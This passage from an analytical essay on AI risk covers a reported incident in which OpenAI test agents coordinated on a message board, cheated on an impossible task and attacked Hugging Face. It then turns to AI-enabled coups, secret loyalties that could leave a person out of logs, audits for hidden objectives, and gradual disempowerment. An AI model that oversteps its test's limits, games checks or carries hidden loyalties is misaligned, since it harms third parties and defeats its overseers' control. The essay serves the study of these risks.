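The two sides differ here mostly in what they choose to mention. Patel's admirers can accept that training caused the behaviour, just as someone who explains a soldier's courage by his training can accept that he was brave.

### Who is responsible when nobody gave the order

Nobody at OpenAI told a model to attack Hugging Face. Salvaggio fears that the word "rogue" makes this fact an excuse, because it presents the technology as a "system from nowhere" with no human decisions behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, similarly says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomy and intent is convenient for OpenAI, because it lets the company escape responsibility while making its models look extremely powerful.

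The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, finds this puzzling. If a group of overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, he says, we would blame OpenAI without first proving that interns have no minds. Newton likewise holds that OpenAI is responsible for its models and doesn't fully control them, so the two sides agree that OpenAI is to blame. Nobody seems to have tested whether mental language has softened the public's view of OpenAI, but it hasn't deterred the authorities so far. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and that he and 14 others have told it to preserve documents.

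The comparison with interns fails in one respect, because interns who hack a company can be guilty themselves, which might leave their employer with only part of the blame. If the deflationary view is right, an AI agent can't be guilty, so all of the responsibility falls on the people who built, tested and supervised it. The deflationary view therefore strengthens the moral case against the developer.

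OpenAI has less of an excuse for the attack because there were warning signs. The agents' activity had already caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security investigation and paused some of its tests, then approved a restart on 7 July. The message board appeared the next day. Greenblatt adds that agents had been using such boards during training since May, according to OpenAI's later account. Many questions were outside the investigators' remit, including how much of this the staff knew in time.

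### Who would have predicted it

Salvaggio says, with hindsight, that a company that trains a model to find security flaws should expect it to find them. Five months earlier, he had published a forecast of sorts in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026). He urged fellow critics to stop pretending that the technology didn't work, and warned of shoddy software, wasted energy, and errors that pile up unseen in public services until someone wrongly loses a benefit. He compared many people's agents acting at once to an unregulated airspace full of "disconnected decisions". The essay gives no sign that he expected agents to connect their decisions, as they did in July.

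Goedecke thinks the human comparison would have predicted the agents' behavior better. Someone who expected agents to behave like people would not be surprised that they formed a hierarchy, argued, and persuaded each other to help the group, whereas someone who held the parrot view would need a new explanation for each of these. He claims that writers were predicting coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents as early as 2009.

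The comparison with people also badly misrepresents how uniformly the agents acted. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. At least one refused after reasoning that the activity was malicious, according to an excerpt in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. If someone asked 533 office workers to break into another company, far more of them would surely refuse. Being copies of one model explains the agents' near-unanimity much better than comradeship does.

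Years of thinking about AI takeover didn't make the event easy to foresee either. Cotra titled her essay on it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Rao also complains that some commentators counted the agents' correct inferences as proof of sophistication, then excused the wrong one about the scoring program because a well-designed test would have checked. If correct and incorrect inferences both count in favor of a theory, it hasn't predicted much.

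The models' past behavior was the most useful guide to what they would do. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave good reason to expect cheating on a test that couldn't be passed honestly. Someone could have predicted this without deciding whether the models had minds, but would probably have failed to foresee the scale of the cooperation, as everyone else did.

The two sides make similar predictions. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expects more incidents of this type, though he is one of the best-known critics of claims about AI's abilities. Dooms writes that the worst accident is yet to happen. Their real disagreement may be over whether such behaviour will appear outside badly run tests. Tuquero describes a small case from August, in which a man asked his AI assistant to book a gym class. It booked classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed and removed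 another person from the waiting list. That task was possible, though one anecdote can't settle the matter.

### What to fix

On the deflationary account, the obvious remedies are in the engineering around the model. Khlaaf says very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. Developers can isolate a test properly, monitor it while it runs, and give the model a way to report that a task is impossible without this counting as a failure. These measures would work equally well whether the model was scheming or had no mind at all.

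They work only where the developer controls the surroundings, however, and companies sell agents for customers to use elsewhere, so the model's own tendencies matter. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address its cause. Dooms, a deflationist, also blames training, and she thinks OpenAI needs a better reward function and perhaps an entirely new way of developing agents. Deflationists who share her view have good reason to want the training examined too.

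The remedies do have different priorities. Repairing the test should nearly solve the problem if impossible tasks and poor security explain nearly everything, but if training has produced a broad tendency to get round obstacles, a repaired test will only hide it. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by giving the same model solvable puzzles under proper supervision and counting how often it still broke the rules. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the internal model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

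## How AI tools can concentrate power

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worried people because they did something nobody had asked for. An AI system that always does as it is told can be dangerous too, depending on who gives the orders. Rulers and would-be rulers have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. If machines did the same work and never refused, a ruler would no longer need those people's consent.

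### The power to refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

Refusing an order doesn't always stop a ruler. In May 1989, Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the order. Refusal only works if many people refuse, or if the few who do are hard to replace.

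*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. Even autocrats need some acceptance from the public. Most of the paper is about a loss of influence that no one seeks, but the same dependence also hinders people who deliberately seek power.

AI can help concentrate power even if it has no mind or goals. The less a system has a will of its own, the better it serves whoever controls it. Unlike a soldier, it has no relatives among the protesters and no ambition to replace the ruler. Developers can and do train models to refuse certain orders, but whoever controls the training can also remove those refusals. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup had no comparable way to change the minds of the Alpha officers who refused to storm the Russian parliament.

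A ruler with a machine army would still need people to repair it, supply its electricity and write its software, and those people could also refuse. But there would be far fewer of them, and political scientists have a theory about what happens when a ruler has fewer people to satisfy.

### Fewer people to satisfy

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, divide a country's people by how much power they have over the leader. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders can spend money on public goods that benefit everybody, such as the rule of law, or on private goods that only their supporters get, such as bribes and monopolies.

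In one example, a leader has $1,000, enough to fund a public good worth $20 to each person. If she needs ten supporters, she can offer them $100 each, which they prefer to the public good. If she needs a hundred, she can offer only $10 each, so they would rather have the public good.

Fear of exclusion also keeps a leader's supporters loyal. A rival can promise them anything, but once in office he will choose his own lasting coalition. A defector has only a W/S chance of a place in it, where W is the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power and S is the number of people they can be drawn from. A leader can therefore give her supporters much less than a rival offers them.

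The table extends the example to a selectorate of 1,000 under three assumptions: the leader has $1,000 every year, spending less on the public good reduces its value proportionally, and supporters value each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's.

| Supporters needed | A rival's best first-year offer to each | What the leader must spend each year | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $20, as a public good | $1,000 on the public good | nothing |
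| 100 | $20, as a public good | about $220 in private payments | about $780 |
| 10 | $100 in private payments | about $101 in private payments | about $899 |

With 500 supporters, private payments to keep them loyal would cost more than the leader has, so everyone gets the public good. With 100, she pays each of them about $2.20 a year, worth $22 over time. The rival offers $20 for one year, after which a defector has a one-in-ten chance of getting the $2.20 a year again, so his offer is worth no more than hers. In the last two rows, everybody outside the coalition gets nothing.

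If AI systems did the work of 490 of the 500 supporters, the leader would move from the top row to the bottom row. The AI systems would not join the coalition, because they don't need to be paid and a rival couldn't bribe them, although he might hack them. In a democracy, however, the coalition consists of voters, and citizens who lose their jobs can still vote. The example applies there only if the leader can ignore or rig elections, and so far she has needed officials and police to help her do that.

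A ruler's supporters usually oppose any attempt to shrink the coalition that keeps him in power, because they can't be sure of surviving the purge. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) describes how Saddam Hussein overcame this opposition in July 1979. Days after becoming president of Iraq, he called leading officials to a meeting and read out the names of 68 alleged plotters, one at a time. Guards led them away, and the remaining officials cheered. A ruler who purges officials normally loses experienced people, but he would lose much less if software could take over their work.

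*Power Tool or Dull Blade* questions how useful selectorate theory's two main concepts are in autocracies where formal rules for changing leaders don't exist or don't matter. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they stay in power, but that coalition size has a larger effect. Two of the three helped create the theory. The table is best read as showing the direction of the change, since its amounts depend on invented assumptions.

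Leaders who still need majority support may try to shape public opinion. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which elites who are uncertain of future majorities have an incentive to divide the public, and AI speeds up the division by making persuasion cheaper. The result is not based on voter data.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, using AI systems much more capable than those of 2025. The paper identifies three risk factors. First, leaders could replace people in the armed forces and government with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Second, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and if those systems helped develop their successors, the loyalties could be passed on. Third, a few people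 could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would give them an enormous advantage in planning, hacking and weapons design.

AI could help people seize power in several ways. Plotters in a military coup could use AI-controlled forces already under their command, or take control of such forces through a security flaw or because the AI was secretly built to obey them. A group with a large lead in AI and robotics could instead build its own weapons and defeat the existing forces. Or an elected leader could dismantle checks on their power one by one, while AI did the work of officials who would otherwise have resigned, leaked information or caused delays.

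An AI system can have a secret loyalty without having a mind, although the word "loyalty" suggests one. It needs only a rule to follow ordinary instructions until its inputs identify a particular person, then follow that person's instructions and leave them out of its logs. A system that advanced that person's interests for years without instructions would need goal-like behaviour, so that risk depends on agency.

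Davidson and colleagues want developers to instruct their models not to help with coups, and to let independent auditors check the models and their training data for secret loyalties. They also want security that even a company's own executives can't bypass, and they want more than one trusted group to have access to the best systems. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

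There is some evidence that audits can find hidden objectives in AI models. In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden tendency and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. An auditor therefore needs the cooperation of the company, whose leaders may be the suspects. Rules that restrain governments have the same weakness, because the people they restrain are often the ones who would have to enact and enforce them.

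One reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup will have to trust the AI, without enough human helpers to control it, and will therefore make it easy for a misaligned system to take power. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it exists only if the AI might pursue ends of its own, so it would not deter a plotter who was sure that the AI was just a tool.

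### The intelligence curse

A ruler can also come to need fewer people without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue has little to gain from educating its people, because it doesn't need to tax their work. Drago and Laine argue that if AI did nearly all the work, states would live on taxes from companies and companies on AI labour, so neither would profit from investing in people. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and people have to extract it.

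Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put the incentive into a formula:

government revenue = R + N × r × φ(g)

Rulers can get revenue by taxing what citizens produce, or from sources that need little work from citizens, such as oil or foreign aid. Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people more productive but also help them to organise a revolt. A ruler who suppresses these freedoms loses tax revenue, but the loss matters less when the ruler has more income from other sources. AI could increase that other income while reducing the revenue from taxing citizens.

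In their data, governments with plenty of such income responded to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and became more likely to turn authoritarian, while those without it provided more public goods and democratised.

Other evidence supports the analogy less well. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over oil industries that foreign companies used to control. If they are right, the political effect of the income depends on who receives it as well as where it comes from.

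Drago and Laine discuss two cases that complicate their argument. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, which they attribute to strong institutions that predated the oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. Yet between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while Equatorial Guinea cut it only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, cited in the paper, explain such differences by arguing that the threat of revolt leads rulers to spend money on the population. Drago and Laine answer that surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat. Their argument therefore depends as much on people losing the power to refuse as on revenue.

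They also suggest watching where states get their money to tell whether the curse has begun. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The United States still resembles the average rich country, since individual income and payroll taxes brought in more than four fifths of federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the political dangers. He describes a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

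### Who can refuse now

Some decisions that soldiers and analysts used to make already depend on a few companies. In August 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September, after staff protests and a review, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

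Something similar happened in the United States. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI quickly reached an agreement, which it said had similar limits. Both companies' refusals were checks on power, but in each case a few executives made the decision and the customer could look for another supplier.

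Surveillance software also reduces the number of officials a government needs. In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for a system that helps it choose whom to deport and track who has left. The contract shows a government buying software for work that used to take many clerks, though its supporters consider this ordinary law enforcement and it is far from a coup.

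Computing power is concentrated too. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their data, and China 15%. Companies' share of that performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

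### Open models and rival powers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, which weakens exclusive access, the third of Davidson and colleagues' risk factors, and lets outsiders study how such systems behave. But users still need chips to run the model. If a government has a thousand times as many chips as a citizens' group using the same model, it can run roughly a thousand times as many copies. Wider access also helps people who want to attack others.

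Rivalry between companies and between states is a stronger check, at least while no one is far ahead. But it does less to protect people within a country. Neither American nor Chinese power has freed North Koreans from their government, and the Microsoft and Anthropic cases suggest that competition between suppliers can make it easier to get around one company's refusal. Rivalry may also push governments to put their best AI projects under central control. Drago and Laine add that a state that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind one that didn't.

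### What would make a tyranny permanent

Tyrannies have always ended or changed so far, which is the best reason to doubt that an AI-enabled one would be an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime as existential, but only if no one can remove it. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates a lasting totalitarian regime that spreads across the world as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity. Martin thinks a modest growth of authoritarianism is more likely and wouldn't be existential, but says these ratings are intuitive judgements.

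In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explains why earlier totalitarian regimes didn't last. One weakness was succession, since less ruthless leaders took power after Stalin and Mao died. Another was that people could see from freer and richer countries that they could live differently. Other regimes fell to invasion, revolt or a coup by insiders.

To be permanent, a tyranny would have to cover the world or be too strong for any outside power to defeat. It would also have to detect opposition before people could organise, and depend on so few insiders that they couldn't overthrow it. AI might help with each of these, but an army of identical machines could share a flaw, and an engineer who found it might disable or take over the whole force at once.

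Of the threats to a dictatorship, succession is the hardest to remove using machines without goal-like behaviour. A dictator could leave the machines to an heir, but the heir might rule less harshly, as Stalin's successors did. To prevent that, the machines would have to keep enforcing the dead ruler's wishes and defeat every attempt to change them, including those by the people then in charge.

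## Gradual disempowerment without machine goals

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Companies, voters and officials could each hand work to AI for sensible reasons and together give up the means of steering what happens next. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The fullest account is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

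Kulveit and colleagues ask why large institutions give people a fair amount of what they want. Part of the reason is that people deliberately control institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions have also needed people's work, spending and consent. The researchers think this need may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Deliberate control also depends on it, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can quickly replace the strikers with software.

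### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Most people can buy goods because others will pay for their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this pattern by doing the new tasks as well. A company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing, and it pays no minimum wage or payroll tax for it. Once employers and students expect software to take over a job, they have less reason to invest in the skills it needs, which brings the change nearer. In the paper's simplified projection, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay in the early years would be little evidence that wages will hold up.

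In a mild version, people could grow richer, through shares or a state income, while controlling an ever smaller part of the economy. In a worse version, they could no longer afford land, energy or food. The 60% figure can't show whether either outcome has begun, because it describes a century in which people did nearly all the thinking.

Ideas have also depended on people to spread them. A belief that ruined the community that held it tended to disappear too, which roughly limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, that limit weakens. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes answered as a volatile, defensive character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from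 other companies then produced a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models reproduce it easily, and this didn't require any model to have the goal of spreading it.

States need taxpayers and soldiers, which also restrains people who seize power deliberately. Kulveit and colleagues add that if officials use AI to draft and interpret legislation, statutes could become too complicated for citizens, or the politicians who vote on them, to follow without more AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) traces a similar outcome to an ordinary political failing, in which decision-makers attend to conspicuous minor issues and neglect important ones that are less visible. Each time AI decides something without them, they lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to object.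 In the end, people still vote and hold formal authority, but neither has much effect.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not keep each other in check, because they can also influence each other in harmful ways. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both the law and public opinion. Fixing a problem in one institution can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it also regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains control over what they read.

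### Taking out the machine's aims

Kulveit and colleagues say in their conclusion that none of this requires agentic action by AI systems, only individuals and institutions that follow their local incentives. But several of their passages describe AI systems or automated institutions as having possessions, interests or attitudes. The table paraphrases five of these passages and restates them without those attributions.

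| As the paper describes it | With people and selection only | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. | Companies that run data centres outbid households and farmers, because each acre or kilowatt earns them more. | Nothing, as long as the companies have paying customers |
| AI systems command a growing share of resources, and some effectively own themselves. | Managers let software spend company money, and the law permits companies that have no human owner. | Independence from human law, which people can change |
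| Culture comes to favour ideas that benefit AI systems. | Text that models reproduce easily gets copied more, and developers train later models on it. | The notion that an AI system gains anything |
| Manipulative content directs human energy towards goals useful to AI systems. | Companies keep whichever version of an app holds its users longest. | A machine that profits |
| An AI-powered state views people as threats or inconveniences. | Agencies that cut delays win bigger budgets, and hearings and appeals cause delays. | Hostility |

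Most of the argument still holds if machines have no goals, but part of it doesn't. If machines want nothing, the final customers must be people. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier scenario in which automated companies trade mostly with each other and have no commercial reason to look after human beings. Those companies would still have shareholders, who would be extremely rich. So without machine goals, the scenario tends towards a concentration of power in a few people.

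The argument extends to the owners only if they compete with one another. If an owner spends profits on her own purposes, her capital grows more slowly than that of an owner who reinvests everything, so over time most capital ends up with owners who use it only for growth. The English landed aristocracy is a partial precedent, since it was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and lost power to entrepreneurs. But this selection is slow, and the owners could agree to stop it.

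Removing machine goals also weakens the case that disempowerment would be hard to reverse. A system with goal-like behaviour might work around attempts to take decisions back from it. Without such systems, only people who profit from the arrangement or depend on it would oppose the change. Obedient AI could even make a reversal easier, because if a parliament decided to change course, its administration would carry out the orders at once. A version of the argument without machine goals therefore needs another reason why people couldn't recover their influence.

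### A model of delegation

Imagine two kinds of company that are alike except that one kind leaves its decisions to AI and grows faster. Let x be the share of all decisions that companies have delegated, and s the difference between the two yearly growth rates. Then

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)

The share grows slowly at first because few companies delegate, and slowly again at the end because few are left that don't. The ratio of delegated to undelegated decisions grows at the constant rate s. This ratio is 1 to 19 when x is 5% and 19 to 1 when x is 95%, so x takes 2 × ln(19)/s years, or about 5.9/s years, to rise from 5% to 95%.

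| Share of decisions delegated | Years after 5%, if s = 0.1 | Years after 5%, if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 3 |
| 50% | 29 | 6 |
| 80% | 43 | 9 |
| 95% | 59 | 12 |

An s of 0.1 could mean that companies that delegate grow by 13% a year and the others by 3%. An s of 0.5 would be an enormous difference in growth, but the same equation also describes companies copying their more successful rivals, which can happen much faster. No term in the equation represents a goal, and it applies equally well to tractors replacing horses. When s is a difference in growth rates, no company changes its decision about whether to delegate.

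The figures for s are only illustrations. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect a low value. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is old for such a fast-moving technology, and it measured how much people used AI to help with work rather than how many decisions they handed over to it. Their historical evidence is better. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

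The model gives every decision equal weight, so choosing printer paper counts as much as sentencing a burglar. It also measures delegation, although the argument is about influence. A patient who follows her doctor's advice has delegated a decision but still runs her own life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use LLMs in real life, holds that deferring to an LLM is a problem only when it has effects such as distorting the person's picture of reality or leading them to value judgements that aren't really their own.

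Delegation can also be hard to see. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that supervisors who get too many approval requests may start approving them by rule of thumb. Human experts may then have no real control over the outcome and be there mainly to take the blame. The paper suggests deliberately making oversight a little harder so that people have to think before they approve. Otherwise, a company could report that people make 80% of its decisions when they only sign them.

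The model also doesn't explain why the change would be permanent. The share never falls, but only because nothing in the equation could lower it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) adds human skill. In its equations, people learn in proportion to the skill they still have and the decisions they still make, and they forget as they delegate. If skill falls close to zero, learning almost stops, and taking the AI away doesn't bring the skill back.

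But in the same equations, skill grows again from any positive amount once people stop delegating, so the loss is irreversible only if nobody keeps the skill at all. A society with libraries and a few enthusiasts who kept the skill would recover slowly, which could still be disastrous if the skill was running the electricity grid. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) uses a related model with two lasting outcomes and a tipping point between them. It also proves that delegating can improve results in the short term but worsen them in the long term, so someone who judges by this year's results could cross the tipping point without noticing.

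### A society that pursues what it can measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an older post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, explains why people might lose control of society's direction even if they never meant to delegate the important decisions. Only the second of its two parts, which is about systems that seek influence, depends on goal-like behaviour.

The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on a difference between two kinds of task. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning makes the first kind of task much easier, which widens the gap between how well people can do the two. For example, the police get better at reducing reported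 crime than at preventing crime, and investors' wealth on paper grows faster than their actual control over resources.

A measure can diverge from what people wanted it to track, as it did for the CoastRunners boat. Christiano adds that people notice and fix such failures only for a while. As the economy grows more complicated, he argues, the fixing becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people hand that over as well, to systems that developers have also trained on something measurable.

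He writes that reform would eventually face opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers". Career and market incentives would be enough to create this opposition, without any conspiracy among machines. A minister loses her job if her honest crime figures make her look worse than her predecessor, and a company that stops misleading its customers loses them to a competitor that still does.

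In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that such a halfway state would be unstable. If people had fairly well-behaved AI, they would use it to build better AI and to undo the manipulation. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano conceded much of this. He said that the period could look pretty brief to an onlooker, and that the first part of the post was misleading in that sense. When things go wrong, he expects robots to take over perhaps a year or so later.

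His concession assumes that some AI systems later seize control. If AI systems never do this, no takeover would cut the period short, and a society run according to its own measures could last a long time. The best hope would then be Shulman's other possibility, that people use obedient AI to repair the damage, which they can do only if they can still tell that something is wrong.

### Many small harms

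Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may run very efficiently after people have lost control of them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related risk in which institutions break down. She distinguishes a decisive hypothesis, in which AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this build-up with climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

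Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these alone would destroy a healthy society, but the damage from each makes the next harder to absorb. Problems also spread between the economy, politics and the military, until a modest shock is enough to cause collapse.

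Machines with goals play little part in Kasirzadeh's scenario. She mentions networks of hijacked devices with "agentic abilities", but criminals could direct those themselves. Her argument gives no reason to think that the collapse would be permanent. It depends on society crossing critical thresholds, and she leaves the question of where they lie to other work. The accumulated harms she lists are plausible, and several have begun, but that doesn't show how close a society suffering from all of them would be to a point of no return.

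### Would people put up with it?

Both accounts have to explain why nobody stops the process. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that neither account can, because both include only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers while society slides towards catastrophe. In his view, real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and countries with different institutions develop differently. He points to the textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", big enough to redirect or halt the AI's development before it arrives.

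The complaint is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose sketch of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries. But it does apply to the delegation model above, and it is easy to add what is missing. Suppose that each year people take back a fraction r of the decisions they have delegated:

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) − r·x

Delegation now levels off at 1 − r/s, which is 70% when s = 0.1 and r = 0.03. If r is at least as large as s, delegation dies out. With the same resistance but s = 0.5, it levels off at 94%, so protest has little effect when the advantage is large.

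The disagreement is then mostly about how r changes as x rises. Jedlička expects anger to grow as more people lose their jobs and their influence, possibly until it erupts without warning. Kulveit and colleagues expect r to fall, because people who no longer earn, fight or pay taxes have less to bargain with, and an automated police force could stop a protest before it starts.

History offers some support to both. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Nuclear power is a better example for him, though its opponents did not lose their wages or votes because of it. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that its dangers provoked a backlash in many countries, which is generally thought to have severely limited its use, even though it was useful and governments supported it.

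The opposition may also be divided. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with other people who work with AI before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If a translator loses clients to a colleague with better software, that colleague has good reason to defend the software. Jedlička imagines such beneficiaries forming a political bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by radicals who have lost out.

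Jedlička's point about different countries also has an answer. If some states restrict delegation and others don't, Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies will be the ones whose people have the least influence. States would then face the same selection as companies. Europe might protect its workers well and still have to follow the others or accept a lasting loss of power. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that a revolt could strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. His argument makes smooth disempowerment less likely but doesn't rule it out.

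### Dependence and permanence

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of the diagnosis. They write that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality, the decline of the free press and the weakening of democracy become more important than the catastrophic risks. They think people and organisations cause these harms by using AI for their own ends, and they blame "the current path of capitalism". But they think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

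Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades, which leaves time to adapt. When machines take over a task, its price usually falls, and people move on to work that machines don't yet do. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this assumes people can still do something that AI can't, and that a job controlling AI preserves human influence only if the controller understands what she approves. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and that they don't know what comes after it.

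A loss of human influence must be permanent to count as existential. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that many reasonable decisions to delegate could add up to a loss of influence while formal authority survives. For the loss to be permanent, they say, people must also have no realistic means of regaining their influence, and dependence alone doesn't show that. Most of the arguments so far support only the claim that people would become dependent. Rivalry between states is the best candidate for making the loss permanent without machine goals, since any state that took decisions back alone would weaken itself. Even that rivalry could end in a treaty, but the governments that signed it would have to be able to tell how much influence their people had left.

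At present, nobody can tell whether gradual disempowerment is happening. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military systems, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. A more direct test would be to try reversing some delegation. For example, a ministry could take back one kind of decision from AI for a month to find out whether its staff still know how to make it.

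## Harm from treating a program as a person

Wrong beliefs about a machine can harm people even when the machine works as intended. A man may follow bad advice because he thinks a chatbot understands his illness, or sit up with one every night because he thinks it would be lonely without him. He would not be mistaken if the chatbot did understand his illness or would be lonely, so this kind of harm exists only if deflationary views are at least partly right. Partly right is enough, since a chatbot could have beliefs in a minimal sense and still not care about anybody. Deflationists therefore have more reason than anyone to worry about this harm, and some sceptics, including the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, count it among the main dangers of AI.

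People who believe a program has a mind may trust its advice too much or become emotionally dependent on it. They may also blame it for what its makers did, or give it legal protections that make it harder to switch off.

### How many people believe it

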